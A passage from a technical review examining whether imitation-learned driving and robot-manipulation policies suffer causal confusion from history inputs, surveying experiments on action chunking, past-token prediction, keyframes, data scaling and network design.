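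Their remedy changes what the planner learns to predict. Where possible, they replace the expert's path with the center line of the lane, as detected by the planner's own perception system. They also train the planner to choose a lane, and they penalize paths that would overlap with the predicted positions of other road users. On Bench2Drive, the resulting planner had a driving score of 78.08 and a success rate of 48.6%, compared with 42.35 and 15.0% for VAD.

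These are large improvements, but the experiments do not test the proposed cause. Huang and colleagues added and removed parts of the training objective, and none of these comparisons removes or alters a suspected input. Their results in merging and overtaking tests show how much each part contributed:

| Training objective | Path error | Average success in merging and overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the expert's path only | 0.87 m | 14.9% |
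| With lane centers as the target | 0.78 m | 25.4% |
| With lane centers and lane choice | 0.75 m | 34.1% |
| With lane centers, lane choice and collision penalty | 0.77 m | 54.2% |
| The three new objectives without imitation | 2.89 m | 33.4% |

The last row is good evidence that closeness to the expert's path is a poor guide to how well a planner drives. A planner that did not imitate that path had more than three times the error of the pure imitator but succeeded more than twice as often. But a collision penalty would help a planner whether or not it had been confused about causes, because the penalty discourages bad paths directly, whereas imitation does so only indirectly.

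*ChauffeurNet* shows that a gap between open-loop and closed-loop results does not by itself reveal causal confusion. Bansal and colleagues compared a plain imitator with their final model. Both received the same inputs, with the trail erased in half of the training examples. The plain imitator's predictions were closer to the recorded paths, but it drove much worse. It hit the parked car in about half of the tests that included one, compared with 10% for the final model. In the 20 tests that began with the car out of position, the plain imitator never recovered, while the final model handled all 20 well. The final model had also trained on artificially disturbed paths and with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. Feedback and missing recovery data are enough to explain this gap.

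Researchers can test whether a planner responds to the right things by removing the true cause from the scene and checking whether the decision changes, as the Waymo team did with stop signs. Oh and Lee did this with vision-language models, which take video and text as input and produce text. They trained five small open models, with one to seven billion parameters, to watch videos of traffic accidents and choose whether to stop, slow down or keep speed. Then they masked the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object, or a patch of background, and measured how often the choice changed.

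Human participants changed their decisions mainly when the accident's cause was masked. Most of the models were not this selective. One version of Qwen2.5-VL, for example, changed its decision in 45.7% of cases when the cause was masked, 45.7% when an irrelevant object was, and 45.8% when part of the background was. Among the five models in their basic form, the rate of changed decisions differed by at most about four percentage points between masking the cause and masking an irrelevant object. Training the models to reason about what would have prevented the accident did not make them more selective, though it made most of them stop more often.

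This is an intervention, and it suggests that these models often do not base their decisions on the relevant object. It is weaker evidence about the failure that de Haan and colleagues described, because the models never controlled a car and the test did not involve their past actions or speed. If a model's answers vary between runs on the same video, that variation would also raise all three percentages and make a real difference harder to see. The test cannot distinguish a model that missed the cause from one that saw it but relied on something else.

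Oh and Lee also found that a planner can improve its open-loop score without reasoning better. In a dataset of mostly straight driving, they examined 2,286 recordings in which the car had moved at least 30 centimeters sideways. A model trained without the extra reasoning planned such a movement in 17.9% of them, compared with 6.0% for a model trained with it. Planning fewer sideways movements can still lower the average error when most recorded paths are straight, so researchers who report only open-loop scores could mistake this tendency for better causal reasoning.

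### What would count as a rate

Projects that put cloned policies on real vehicles show that such policies can drive, but they offer little information about how often the failure occurs, because their designers had taken precautions against it. Pomerleau removed an input that carried over information from the previous image before his van drove on roads. LeCun and colleagues gave their truck only the current pair of images. At Waymo, Bansal and colleagues erased the trail of past positions in half of the examples and left out recordings of long stops, which should reduce inertia. Their policy then drove a real car, handling stop signs and turns as it had in simulation.

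None of the driving studies described here measures how often the failure appears, although Codevilla and colleagues come close with their count of stationary cars. Two quantities are worth measuring. The first is the share of policies that drive worse because of an input they didn't need. To estimate it, researchers would have to train each system in a representative set with and without its history and ego status, using several random seeds. The second is the share of a policy's failures that come from relying on the wrong input, which is likely to matter more to a developer with a finished system.

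Measuring the second quantity requires an intervention at the moment of failure. When a simulated car remains stopped at a green light, researchers could pause the simulation, change the speed reading from zero to a slow crawl, and leave the image unchanged. If the car then drives off, the policy had detected that it could go, but the zero speed reading was keeping it stopped. If the car stays stopped, the policy more likely failed to detect the green light. Suppose that 60 of 300 test drives fail, that the car is stuck in 24 of those failures, and that it drives off after the change in 15 of those 24. Inertia would then account for 25% of the failures and 5% of all drives. Attributing all 24 stuck cars to inertia would have put its share of the failures at 40%.

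Such a test needs a control, because a policy might drive off whenever its speed reading is above zero. Researchers would make the same change to the speed reading for cars correctly waiting at a red light, and count a failure as inertia only if the policy continues to wait there. The altered reading also conflicts with the image, which shows a car at rest, so the policy may react to a combination absent from its training data. Making the change small and limiting it to a single frame would reduce this problem. The result would still apply only to the simulator's mix of traffic, since a route with many red lights gives a policy more chances to get stuck than an open highway does.

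## How often does it appear in robot manipulation?

Most policies for robot arms avoid the problem the same way LeCun and colleagues' truck did, by acting only on the current camera images and joint positions. Some tasks can't be done this way. A robot that has to put two spoons of sugar in a coffee needs to know whether it has already added one, and it can't tell by looking at the coffee. Researchers who build memory into robots for such tasks usually also train a version without it. Comparing the two versions gives the best available evidence of how often a history harms performance in manipulation.

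### A direct test for copying

Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, tested whether policies with a history copy their own past actions. They used three simulated tasks from robomimic, a benchmark built on human demonstrations with robot arms. As Wen and colleagues had done, they measured how well a small network could predict each action from earlier ones, on the policy's own runs and on the human demonstrations. They then compared the two mean squared errors:

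action predictability ratio = ε_expert / ε_policy.

A ratio above 1 means that the policy's past actions predict its next action better than the expert's past actions predict the expert's next action, as expected from a copycat. If the ratio is below 1, they predict it less well.

The result depended on the type of policy. A regression policy predicts a single action. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an action remains, so it can represent several ways of doing the same task. Regression policies had ratios above 1. Diffusion policies, which are now common in robotics, had ratios about 10 to 100 times lower than the expert's. Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies make too little use of past actions, which is the opposite of copycat behavior.

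The low ratios are good evidence that the diffusion policies weren't copying, but weaker evidence that they neglected the past. If a policy acted like the expert but added independent random noise to every action, with nine times the variance of the expert's prediction error, its ratio would be at most 0.1, even though it used the past exactly as the expert does. The diffusion policies were also failing at the tasks, with success rates of 17%, 0% and 0%, and a failing robot may act erratically for many reasons. The high ratios of the regression policies don't necessarily mean copying either, because of the averaging effect that a reviewer pointed out to Wen and colleagues.

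### One history, opposite effects

Torne and colleagues trained both types of policy on six simulated tasks, once with almost no history and once with the last 16 observations, so comparing the success rates shows whether the history did any harm. They took four of the tasks from existing benchmarks and designed the other two, Long Square and Long ALOHA, so that the robot has to remember where an object was at the start.

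| Task | Diffusion, no history | Diffusion, plain history | Regression, no history | Regression, plain history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 67% ± 3 | 59% ± 1 | 64% ± 8 | 31% ± 31 |
| Square | 79% ± 6 | 17% ± 1 | 19% ± 1 | 78% ± 3 |
| Tool Hang | 51% ± 14 | 0% ± 0 | 14% ± 4 | 40% ± 5 |
| Transport | 60% ± 8 | 0% ± 0 | 48% ± 3 | 51% ± 1 |
| Long ALOHA | 28% ± 4 | 20% ± 19 | 43% ± 3 | 100% ± 0 |
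| Long Square | 12% ± 5 | 3% ± 2 | 0% ± 0 | 89% ± 1 |

Averaged over the six tasks, the history raised the success of regression policies, which looked like copycats, from 31% to 65%. It lowered the success of diffusion policies, which showed the opposite of copying, from 50% to 17%. The gain for regression policies fits the earlier results of Wen and colleagues on simulated robots.

Copycat behavior can't explain the losses of the diffusion policies. Another kind of causal misidentification still could, because a series of images contains much besides past actions that might correlate with what the expert does next. The table doesn't establish this, since it shows only that the history made these policies worse.

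Torne and colleagues improved the diffusion policies by training them to retain information about the past. Their method, past-token prediction, requires the policy to output the actions that led up to the present as well as the ones that come next. Wen and colleagues did nearly the opposite, training their network to discard what it could about the previous action. Past-token prediction raised the average success rate of diffusion policies from 17% to 81%, while regression policies improved only from 65% to 68%.

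While it runs, the policy can also generate several candidate plans and carry out the one whose reconstructed past best matches what the robot actually did. Choosing among five candidates instead of using one raised success by about five percentage points on three difficult tasks.

In a further test, the diffusion policies received their previous 16 actions directly, much as the policies in the 2019 experiments received the last action. Their performance didn't improve. It was still poor without past-token prediction and good with it, so lack of access to past actions wasn't the problem.

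On real robots, the pattern was similar. The four tasks were moving a block to the other side, carrying two scoops of material, swapping one mug for another, and swapping one roll of tape for another. Policies without a history succeeded in 15% of trials on average, policies with a plain history scored near zero on three of the four tasks, and past-token prediction reached 70%. Policies without a history replaced the wrong object or lost count of the scoops, while those with a plain history missed grasps and put objects down in the wrong place, even though grasping and placing need no memory.

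### Histories missing from the demonstrations

In *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang et al., 2026), diffusion policies with a plain history did not collapse on three simulated tasks that a robot can't solve from the current image alone, although they fell well short of a policy that received the true state as an input. In one task, Fixed-Password, the robot has to type 1112134 on nine buttons whose positions change in every episode, and nothing in view shows how many digits it has already entered.

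Sobol Mark and colleagues made two design choices that helped prevent the collapse. One was to train the image-processing part of the network on all the frames in the history, whereas Torne and colleagues had trained it on short histories and then frozen it to save computation. Freezing it lowered the score on Fixed-Password from 55.5% to 43.5%. But freezing can't fully explain the earlier failures, because Torne and colleagues' regression policies had the same kind of frozen component and still benefited from the history.

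The other choice was long action chunks. In action chunking, a policy predicts a sequence of future actions and carries out all or part of it before taking a new observation. Sobol Mark and colleagues compared policies that predicted 10 actions with policies that predicted 50. They trained a classifier to predict, from a policy's internal features, how many buttons had been pressed so far. The classifier was accurate for both kinds of policy on expert recordings. On the policies' own runs, its error rate was 7.2 times as high as on expert recordings with short chunks, which is close to guessing, and 2.9 times as high with long ones.

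Much of the benefit of long chunks must come from training, though some could come from the robot looking less often and so having fewer chances to react to its own mistakes. A policy trained to predict 50 actions still did much better than the short-chunk policy when it carried out only 10 before looking again. Training on long chunks may help because it makes copying the previous action a poor way to reduce the training error. If an expert changes action at 5% of steps, independently of what came before, repeating the previous action is right at 95% of single steps, but it gets only 60% of 10-step chunks and 8% of 50-step chunks entirely right.

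Sobol Mark and colleagues then tried to fix the features directly. On Fixed-Password, they also trained the policy to predict the number of buttons pressed, which is the information it needs from its history. Predictions became more accurate on held-out expert recordings, but on the policy's own runs accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, barely above the 14% expected from guessing among seven equally common answers. The task score fell from 56% to 19%.

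(The score is the share of digits entered correctly, not the share of complete passwords. Four of the seven digits are ones, so a robot that pressed 1 seven times would score 57%, and a score of 56% doesn't by itself show that the plain policy kept track of its progress.)

They blame poor coverage of possible histories, whose number grows exponentially with their length. If each frame could show ten distinguishable situations, a history of five past frames and the current one could take a million forms, but a typical dataset for one of their real-robot tasks has about 200 demonstrations. Most of these demonstrations also look alike, because skilled operators make few mistakes. A network can therefore infer the number of buttons pressed from some regularity in the experts' timing or movements, but this inference fails as soon as the robot hesitates or misses a button.

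### Real robots and keyframes

Sobol Mark and colleagues also tested four tasks on a real robot with two arms:

- **Drawer Search:** find a set of keys hidden in one of six drawers and drop them in the middle of the table.
- **Marshmallows:** move exactly two handfuls into a bowl that already contains some, then press a button.
- **Mug Replacement:** swap the mug in a coffee machine for another.
- **Stacking Puzzle:** sort three stacked pieces by color, then stack them again in the original order.

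Big Picture Policies (BPP) replaces most of the history with a few keyframes. An engineer chooses an event that matters in the task, such as the hand picking up a mug. About once a second, the system queries a vision-language model on whether this event has just happened. The policy gets the current images and the frames where the answer changed from no to yes. The answers take three to five seconds to arrive, so during training the algorithm hides any keyframe from the last three seconds.

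| Task | Current observation | Plain history | Past-token prediction | Keyframes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Search | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Mug Replacement | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Stacking Puzzle | 6.5% | 21% | 52% | 56% |
| Average | 14.4% | 12.8% | 31.8% | 53.6% |

The averages combine success rates on three tasks with a different score for the Stacking Puzzle, the share of the task completed before the first mistake. Only two of 18 attempts at the puzzle succeeded fully with keyframes, two with past-token prediction, and none with the other methods. On the remaining three tasks, the average success rates are 17% with the current observation, 10% with a plain history, 25% with past-token prediction and 53% with keyframes.

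The harm from the plain history is uncertain because there were few trials. In Drawer Search, the difference is two successes out of 18 against none. The percentages for Marshmallows and Mug Replacement would fit 20 trials each. If that is the number, there were three fewer successes with the plain history on one task and one more on the other. Any of these differences could be due to chance.

The robots' failures are more informative. Policies given only the current observation repeated themselves, opening and closing the same drawer or pressing the button after one handful. Policies given a plain history sometimes carried an empty gripper to the bowl and went through the motion of dropping marshmallows, or tried another grasp after a successful one. These policies appeared to replay the order of events in the demonstrations regardless of what the cameras showed. This behavior resembles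 the brake-light failure more closely than the low predictability ratios did, although the policy repeats a sequence here rather than its last action.

Past-token prediction helped on two tasks and did little on the other two. Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute the difference to what can be inferred from past actions. In Mug Replacement, the arm's earlier movements show which mug it has already moved. In Drawer Search, the arm pulls back from a drawer in the same way whether the drawer was empty or the grasp failed, so a policy can reconstruct its past actions perfectly and still lack a record of where it has looked. The explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results.

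### Which explanation the coverage result favors

Poor coverage is close to what Spencer and colleagues call the hard regime, in which the learner reaches states the expert never visited. A missed grasp adds an event to the history that the recordings may not contain, in which case they don't constrain what the policy does next. In the password test, the network received the correct value of the variable that mattered and still learned to compute it from evidence that failed in use. Giving a network the variable the expert responds to is therefore not enough if the network can infer it in a way that works only for expert histories.

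The causal account explains part of this equally well. The evidence that failed, perhaps the rhythm of an expert's movements, is a nuisance variable in de Haan and colleagues' sense. The keyframe method also resembles theirs, since it keeps only the inputs that matter, but an engineer chooses those inputs in advance, whereas de Haan and colleagues search for them through trial runs. Removing irrelevant frames also makes the robot's histories look more like the demonstrations, so the same change discards nuisance variables and reduces covariate shift.

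Researchers could test the coverage diagnosis more directly by applying DAgger to a policy with a plain history. If the diagnosis is right, this should repair the policy without removing any input. Sobol Mark and colleagues don't report such a test. In their closest experiment, they added more demonstrations of Mug Replacement, and the policy with a plain history eventually matched the one with keyframes.

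They also argue that regularization, meaning extra training objectives that restrict what a network learns, can't solve the problem because it adds no coverage. Their evidence comes from past-token prediction and their own password objective. They did not test the regularizer that Seo and colleagues proposed in 2023, which limits how much information about past actions enters the policy's features. That regularizer might still work for tasks where copying is the main problem.

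### Memory that is right about one thing and wrong about another

A fruit-swapping experiment in *History-Guided Video Diffusion* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how one history can contain both a cause and a nuisance variable. An apple and an orange lie in two of three marked areas on a table, and a robot arm has to swap them using the empty area. The arm must remember where each fruit started, but it must also look at where each one is now, because a person may push the fruit around within its area while the robot is working.

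The 300 demonstrations came from a planning program that always placed the first fruit in the exact center of the empty area and later picked it up from there. Nobody disturbed the fruit during these recordings. Another 300 short recordings showed the arm trying again after narrowly missing a fruit, without moving the fruit to a new area.

A policy with the full history did well as long as nobody interfered. When a person moved the fruit away from the center, the arm often went to the center anyway, closed its gripper on nothing, and carried on as if it held the fruit. Policies with a short history reacted to the moved fruit but couldn't complete the swap, because their history was too short to keep track of the plan.

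The policy uses the history to choose which area to go to next, and for that choice the history is a real cause of the right action. Where to close the gripper depends only on where the fruit is now, so the remembered position is a nuisance variable for that decision. De Haan and colleagues' masks keep or remove an input entirely, so they could not separate these two uses. Because a person moves the fruit, the failure can also occur without feedback from the policy's own actions, so it belongs with the case of the bowl beside the coffee cup rather than with drift.

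Song and colleagues addressed the problem by mixing policies while the robot was running. At each step of removing noise from a planned action, they combined the corrections suggested by three versions of the model: one given only the current frame, one given four frames and one given the full history. The full-history version had a weight of 0.2, and the other two had 0.45 each. The mixture succeeded in 83% of trials with disturbances, but success fell to 28% when a person knocked the fruit out of the closing gripper.

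The remedy works because the recordings contain each skill separately, though never together. Song and colleagues' coverage argument is that a long history can be unfamiliar as a whole while its most recent part is familiar. The mixture then relies on the familiar part, which doesn't require identifying the misleading feature of the long history.

### People act on what they saw a moment ago

Human demonstrators give robots another reason to use past observations. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion policy to predict the next 20 actions from one observation. They used Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. This let them test whether the observation from the same moment or an earlier one best predicts a given human action.

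The observation from 10 steps earlier gave the lowest held-out error. That is a delay of half a second, since the recordings have 20 steps per second. Every delay shorter than 18 steps gave a lower error than no delay. If people acted only on the current observation, an older one could not contain more information about the action, because it would influence the action only through the current one.

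Opening a drawer shows where the extra information comes from. The demonstrator lowers the gripper to the handle, pauses for, say, ten steps, and then pulls. The image doesn't change during the pause, so the current image alone doesn't show when the pause should end. A policy that receives only that image learns to start pulling with a probability of about one in ten at each step, and it will still be waiting after 20 steps in 12% of attempts. A policy that also receives the image from ten steps earlier can time the pull, because that image shows the gripper still on its way down until the pause is due to end.

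A policy that received its previous action in this situation would learn that waiting usually follows waiting. Codevilla and colleagues described this inertia problem in self-driving cars. An older image and the previous action are both part of the history, but the policy can learn when to move only from the image.

These findings conflict with an assumption in de Haan and colleagues' causal graph, in which the past influences the expert's action only through the current state. Part of the past appears to influence human demonstrators' actions directly, so removing the history to prevent copying would also remove a cause of those actions. The evidence is correlational, since nobody changed what the demonstrators saw. But people need a fraction of a second to respond to what they see, which makes a causal reading plausible.

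### Delay also weakens feedback

Lazzati and colleagues used the same networks to control robots in several ways. A "current" policy carries out only the action predicted for the present step. A chunked policy carries out several predicted actions before taking a new observation. A delayed policy takes an observation at every step but uses the action from a prediction made a few steps earlier. A random-delay policy does the same but picks a new delay at each step.

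| Benchmark | Current | Chunked | Delayed | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Can (robomimic) | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| Square (robomimic) | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Transport (robomimic) | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Tool Hang (robomimic) | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

Older observations worked better than current ones in every row of the table. The demonstrators' delayed reactions explain only part of this advantage. Across the 90 Libero tasks, chunking did not help much more where older observations were better predictors of the expert's actions, and it still raised success substantially on some tasks where the current observation predicted them about as well.

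The rest of the benefit comes partly from slower feedback. When a policy makes a small mistake, the newest observation already contains it and the older ones don't. Lazzati and colleagues prove a version of this for smooth, deterministic systems. If a task has H steps and the policy's error on the expert's states is ε, the extra cost of a policy that uses the current state can grow like 2^H · ε. For a policy that acts on observations k steps old, or in chunks of k actions, it grows at most like

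(k + 1)^(H/k) · ε,

provided the policy still predicts the expert well that far ahead. With 20 steps and a delay of 10, the two factors are about a million and 121. These are worst cases, and real robots do far better, but the comparison doesn't involve any nuisance variable. It is a purely feedback-driven effect, of the kind that Spencer and colleagues emphasize.

Lazzati and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between delayed and chunked policies to an averaging effect. A chunked policy learns to predict each action from many delays, and switching among these predictions makes it less dependent on the errors of any one. Random delays have the same advantage, which would explain why they nearly match chunking on Tool Hang when a fixed delay doesn't. The ranking was the same on a real robot arm that put a carrot in a bowl, took bread from a toaster and put sushi in a cup, with 50 trials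 per method. At 50 to 60 actions per second, however, single-step delays could no longer replace chunking.

None of these policies received a full history. Lazzati and colleagues remark that policies that do usually perform very poorly. Like Sobol Mark and colleagues, they suspect that the number of possible histories grows too fast for small datasets. A delayed policy avoids this problem because it uses past information without receiving more inputs than an ordinary policy.

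### Memory in a large robot model

Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) report in *MEM* that a large robot model can have a memory without performing worse. They started from π0.6, a vision-language-action model, which is a network trained first on images and text and then on robot data so that it can output actions. They gave it two kinds of memory: a video encoder that condenses recent camera frames, and a written summary that covers up to 15 minutes and that the model updates as it works.

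The memory helped on tasks that needed it. Without memory, the robot had to guess which of four drawers held an object it had watched someone put away, and it succeeded 25% of the time. On difficult tasks that don't require memory, such as folding laundry, the version with memory matched the original. The comparison used only ten trials per task, so it could have missed a moderate drop in performance. Still, the result contrasts sharply with that of the plain-history diffusion policies, which lost basic motor skills.

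Torne, Pertsch and colleagues credit varied training data with preventing causal confusion. Their data include demonstrations of differing speed and quality as well as internet videos. They tested this explanation only in part. A version first trained on the same robot data without memory, then given memory late in training, used it noticeably less well. This shows that early training with memory matters, but not that varied data prevented causal confusion.

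Another of their comparisons isolates feedback unusually well. The model did significantly worse when they replaced the written summary with a list of all the instructions it had issued to itself. In the demonstrations, an instruction such as "pick up bowl" nearly always appears once, because the human succeeds at the first attempt. When the robot fails, the model issues the instruction again, so its own output soon adds repetitions to its later input that were rare or absent in training. The summary avoids this by leaving out failed attempts.

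Including failures can sometimes help, though. For short-term memory, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues let the robot fail, had a person demonstrate the correction, and kept the failed attempt in the model's memory during training. The robot learned to change its grip after missing a chopstick and to try the other side of a fridge door that wouldn't open. A model without memory, trained on the same corrections, was much less able to adapt. So a record of past mistakes can help or hurt the same robot, depending on whether the training data show what to do after them. This strongly supports the coverage diagnosis.

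Joint readings are another possible shortcut, because a series of them records almost directly what the motors did. Torne, Pertsch and colleagues tried a memory made only of past joint readings. It worked when the robot had to remember its own movements and failed when it had to remember its surroundings, such as which drawer held an object. This result doesn't show whether joint readings encourage copying. In the experiments of Torne, Tang and colleagues and of Sobol Mark and colleagues, the policies received past images and past joint readings together, so either could have caused a drop in performance.

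### A count by task

The two studies that report results for each task allow a rough count of how often a plain history changed performance compared with little or no history. In the table, a difference in simulation counts as clear if it is larger than the sum of the two spreads. On the real robot, a difference worth three trials or fewer counts as unclear. That includes the Stacking Puzzle, where the history raised the score by 14.5 points but the robot never completed the task either way.

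| Policies | Hurt | Helped | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, six simulated tasks (Torne, Tang and colleagues) | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Regression, the same six tasks | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Diffusion, four real tasks (Sobol Mark and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 7 |

These 16 comparisons are not a representative sample of robot manipulation. Sobol Mark and colleagues chose tasks that require memory, as did Torne, Tang and colleagues for two of theirs, so a history had more opportunity to help than it would have on ordinary tasks. On the other hand, both groups were presenting a remedy and had little reason to tune the plain version carefully. All five harmful cases come from one paper and one training recipe. On the same tasks, a history of the same length never clearly hurt regression policies, so the number of harmful cases depends at least as much on the policy's design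 and training as on the task.

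## Does the failure disappear with more data and larger models?

Scaling up is the most direct way to test the competing diagnoses because they predict different results. If a history hurts because the policy has seen too few demonstrations, more demonstrations should remove the harm. If the network is too weak to represent the expert's policy, a larger network should remove it. Neither should be enough if the expert acts on something the policy cannot observe, or if the expert's demonstrations are so alike that new ones add little. If the failure persisted with unlimited data, a shortage of demonstrations could not explain it, but covariate shift still could.

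### More demonstrations shrink the loss

Agarwal, Wei and colleagues at MIT trained nearly 200 diffusion policies on five simulated tasks for *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026), the most detailed test of this kind with ordinary amounts of data. They varied how many past observations each policy received and how many demonstrations it learned from. Three of the tasks need little or no memory: lifting a cube, fitting a square nut onto a peg, and pushing a T-shaped block onto a target. In the other two, the robot has to move a block to the center, retreat, and then put the block back on the side it came from. It pushes the block in one of these tasks (push-and-return) and grasps it in the other. The longest histories ranged from 20 observations on the first three tasks to 80 on push-and-return.

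| Task | Needs memory | Demonstrations | Effect of a long history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | No | 25, 50 or 100 | No loss with any amount of data |
| Square | No | 50, 100 or 200 | Loss with 50, no significant loss with 200 |
| Push-T | No | 80, 160 or 320 | Loss with 80, smaller with more |
| Grasp-and-return | Yes | 12, 24 or 48 | Gain with every amount |
| Push-and-return | Yes | 24, 48 or 96 | Loss with 24, gain with 48 or 96 |

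This is what we would expect if the cause were a shortage of data. Push-and-return can't be solved without the history, yet with 24 demonstrations, policies given the history did worse than policies without it. With 48 demonstrations, they did better.

The individual success rates are less certain than the trend. Each comes from a single training run. For most policies, Agarwal and colleagues tested up to 13 saved versions in 200 trials each and reported the best result. If all 13 versions had a true success rate of 50%, the best would score about 56% by luck. Reporting the best version inflates the results for both short and long histories, but an engineer with a real robot usually can't choose a policy this way.

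The design of the network mattered as much as the amount of data. One common design joins all the observations into a single long list. Agarwal and colleagues preferred cross-attention, which keeps the observations from each moment separate and lets the network weight them differently. The two designs performed similarly with short histories, but cross-attention did better with long histories and few demonstrations, though more data narrowed the gap. A diffusion transformer like the one Torne, Tang and colleagues had used mostly failed, and more demonstrations did not noticeably improve it.

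The transformer result plausibly explains the five harmful cases counted in the previous section, which all came from that earlier study. The type of network can't be the only cause, because Sobol Mark and colleagues also used a diffusion transformer and their plain-history policies did not collapse in simulation.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried the marshmallow task on a real robot, using 100 demonstrations, a plain history of 92 observations and the cross-attention network. They report a high success rate over 20 trials. The plain-history policy of Sobol Mark and colleagues had succeeded in only 25% of trials, less than a policy without memory. The two studies used different robots, and the MIT robot finished by touching a small platform of red blocks instead of pressing a button, so the network design may not explain the improvement. The result still shows that a plain history can work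 on a task where it had previously failed.

### What the long-history policies failed to learn

In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues examined why long histories do harm when data is scarce. They compared saved versions of policies trained on 50 demonstrations of the square-nut task, using the design that joins all observations into one list. As the history grew longer, error fell on both the training and held-out data, but the success rate also fell. De Haan and colleagues had found the same mismatch after adding the previous action to the screen in Pong.

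Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting, which they say makes covariate shift worse. Overfitting usually means that a model does worse on new recordings from the same source, but these policies got better at predicting new expert recordings and failed only on the states they reached themselves. Causal misidentification would produce the same three trends, and they write that rigorous work on whether it affects diffusion policies "remains to be done".

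In the push-and-return task, policies trained with long histories on 24 demonstrations often failed to push the block properly, but when they succeeded, they usually returned it to the correct side. Their memory therefore worked, but the long history impaired pushing, for which a short history is enough. Torne and colleagues had seen something similar on real robots, which missed grasps when given a history.

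Grasping tolerated such errors better. In the grasp-and-return demonstrations, the gripper always closed on the middle of the brick. The long-history policies missed the middle by more than a centimeter on average but still succeeded, because an off-center grasp holds. In Ross and colleagues' linear bound, this corresponds to a small u, meaning that a single wrong action does little harm. This tolerance may be why 12 demonstrations were enough for grasping and 24 were too few for pushing, where a slightly misplaced push turns the block.

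Policies with short histories performed poorly at grasp-and-return with 12, 24 and 48 demonstrations, as the hidden-variable diagnosis predicts. A gripper holding a brick looks much the same on the way to the center as on the way back. Four observations were too few to identify the phase of the task, so the policy kept switching between the two plans, and the jittery movements took it into unfamiliar states. In the pushing version, the pusher's position beside the block shows which way it is going, and short-history policies completed the movements reliably, though they did not retain which side was correct.

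When data is scarce, Agarwal and colleagues recommend training one network on histories of many different lengths. With the smallest datasets, this raised success to between 1.25 and 2 times that of the best plain long-history policy, depending on the task, and roughly matched the best short-history policy. The method resembles the first step of de Haan and colleagues' remedy, which trains one network to act from random subsets of its inputs. Their remedy then searches for the right subset, which Agarwal and colleagues' method doesn't do.

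### Endless data does not remove it

The MIT study varied the amount of data only fourfold. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) used far more data by replacing the human demonstrator with a program. (Levine also co-authored the 2019 causal paper.) Park and Levine's benchmark, OCBench, simulates a robot arm and can record up to 200,000 demonstration steps per second on one graphics processor, so a policy can train on a stream of new demonstrations instead of a fixed dataset. By default, it records 25,000 new episodes for every 100,000 training updates and discards the old ones. On the simplest tasks, an episode lasts about 700 steps, so training uses each recorded step only about six times.

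Park and Levine found that adding the previous 24 states, about half a second of movement, to a policy's input lowered its error in predicting the demonstrator's actions but could make the robot perform worse. This happened in a basic task, and a shortage of demonstrations can't explain it. The policies used flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Park and Levine compared policies given only the current state with policies also given the history, both when the policies predicted one action at a time and when they predicted 25 actions and carried them all out.

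It is harder to judge how much worse the policies did, because Park and Levine show success rates as curves averaged over two random seeds, and results can differ a lot between two seeds, as Codevilla and colleagues found in driving. Policies that chose one action at a time from the current state already failed almost every time, so any large loss must have come from those that predicted 25 actions.

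Park and Levine offer two explanations and do not choose between them. One is causal confusion, in which the policy learns to repeat its previous action. The other is that using history as input gives a policy a larger input space, which makes it more vulnerable to covariate shift in general. Copying the previous action seems the less likely explanation for policies that predict 25 actions at a time, since long action chunks discourage it. But a policy can rely on some other regularity in the demonstrator's past movements, and that would still be causal misidentification.

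A related experiment shows that old information isn't harmful in itself. A policy that chose one action at a time from a single observation, taken between zero and nine steps earlier, performed well, though not as well as one that predicted 25 actions. This result fits the larger-input explanation, since one observation in the one-block task contains 28 numbers and a history of 25 observations contains 700. It also fits copying, because a single old observation reveals the latest action less directly than a series does.

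### Larger networks help, but not with everything

Park and Levine found that larger networks did better on these simple tasks, up to about half a billion parameters, even though the policies received exact positions instead of camera images. A network that seems large enough for moving one block may therefore be too small to represent the demonstrator. Park and Levine do not report repeating the history comparison with networks of different sizes, so a larger network might have removed the performance loss.

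More data and larger networks do not always improve performance. In two tasks, policies trained on 10,000 episodes did slightly but significantly better than policies trained on 50,000 or 30,000 episodes from the same program. Codevilla and colleagues had seen the same reversal in driving and attributed it to a lack of variety in the extra recordings. In these two tasks, however, the small and large datasets were random samples from one source, so a difference in content cannot explain the reversal. It persisted when Park and Levine made the network four times larger. In the MIT study, with a history of 80 observations and limited data, a cross-attention network with 151 million parameters did better than a network with about 235 million that joined the observations into one list.

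Even changing the units of the inputs affected success. Park and Levine multiplied the position coordinates by 10 or by 0.1, which leaves the information unchanged, and trained on endless new data. The policies had almost identical errors on the demonstrations, but their success rates differed substantially. On one of these tasks, they had the demonstrator's program replan from each state the policy reached. The policy's distance from those plans predicted success better than its held-out error did. Training had produced several policies that chose similar actions in the demonstrator's states but different actions elsewhere. De Haan and colleagues describe the same ambiguity with the brake light, but in Park and Levine's experiments all the policies had the same information and nobody had added a misleading input.

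### Does the demonstrator have a hidden plan?

The OCBench demonstrator is a program that acts on a plan the policies never observe. At the start of an episode, it randomly chooses points for the arm to pass through, along with the speed, the grasping angle and sometimes the strategy, and then follows a smooth curve through those points. Two episodes can therefore pass through the same position and continue differently, and the plan that separates them is a hidden variable for a policy that receives only the current state.

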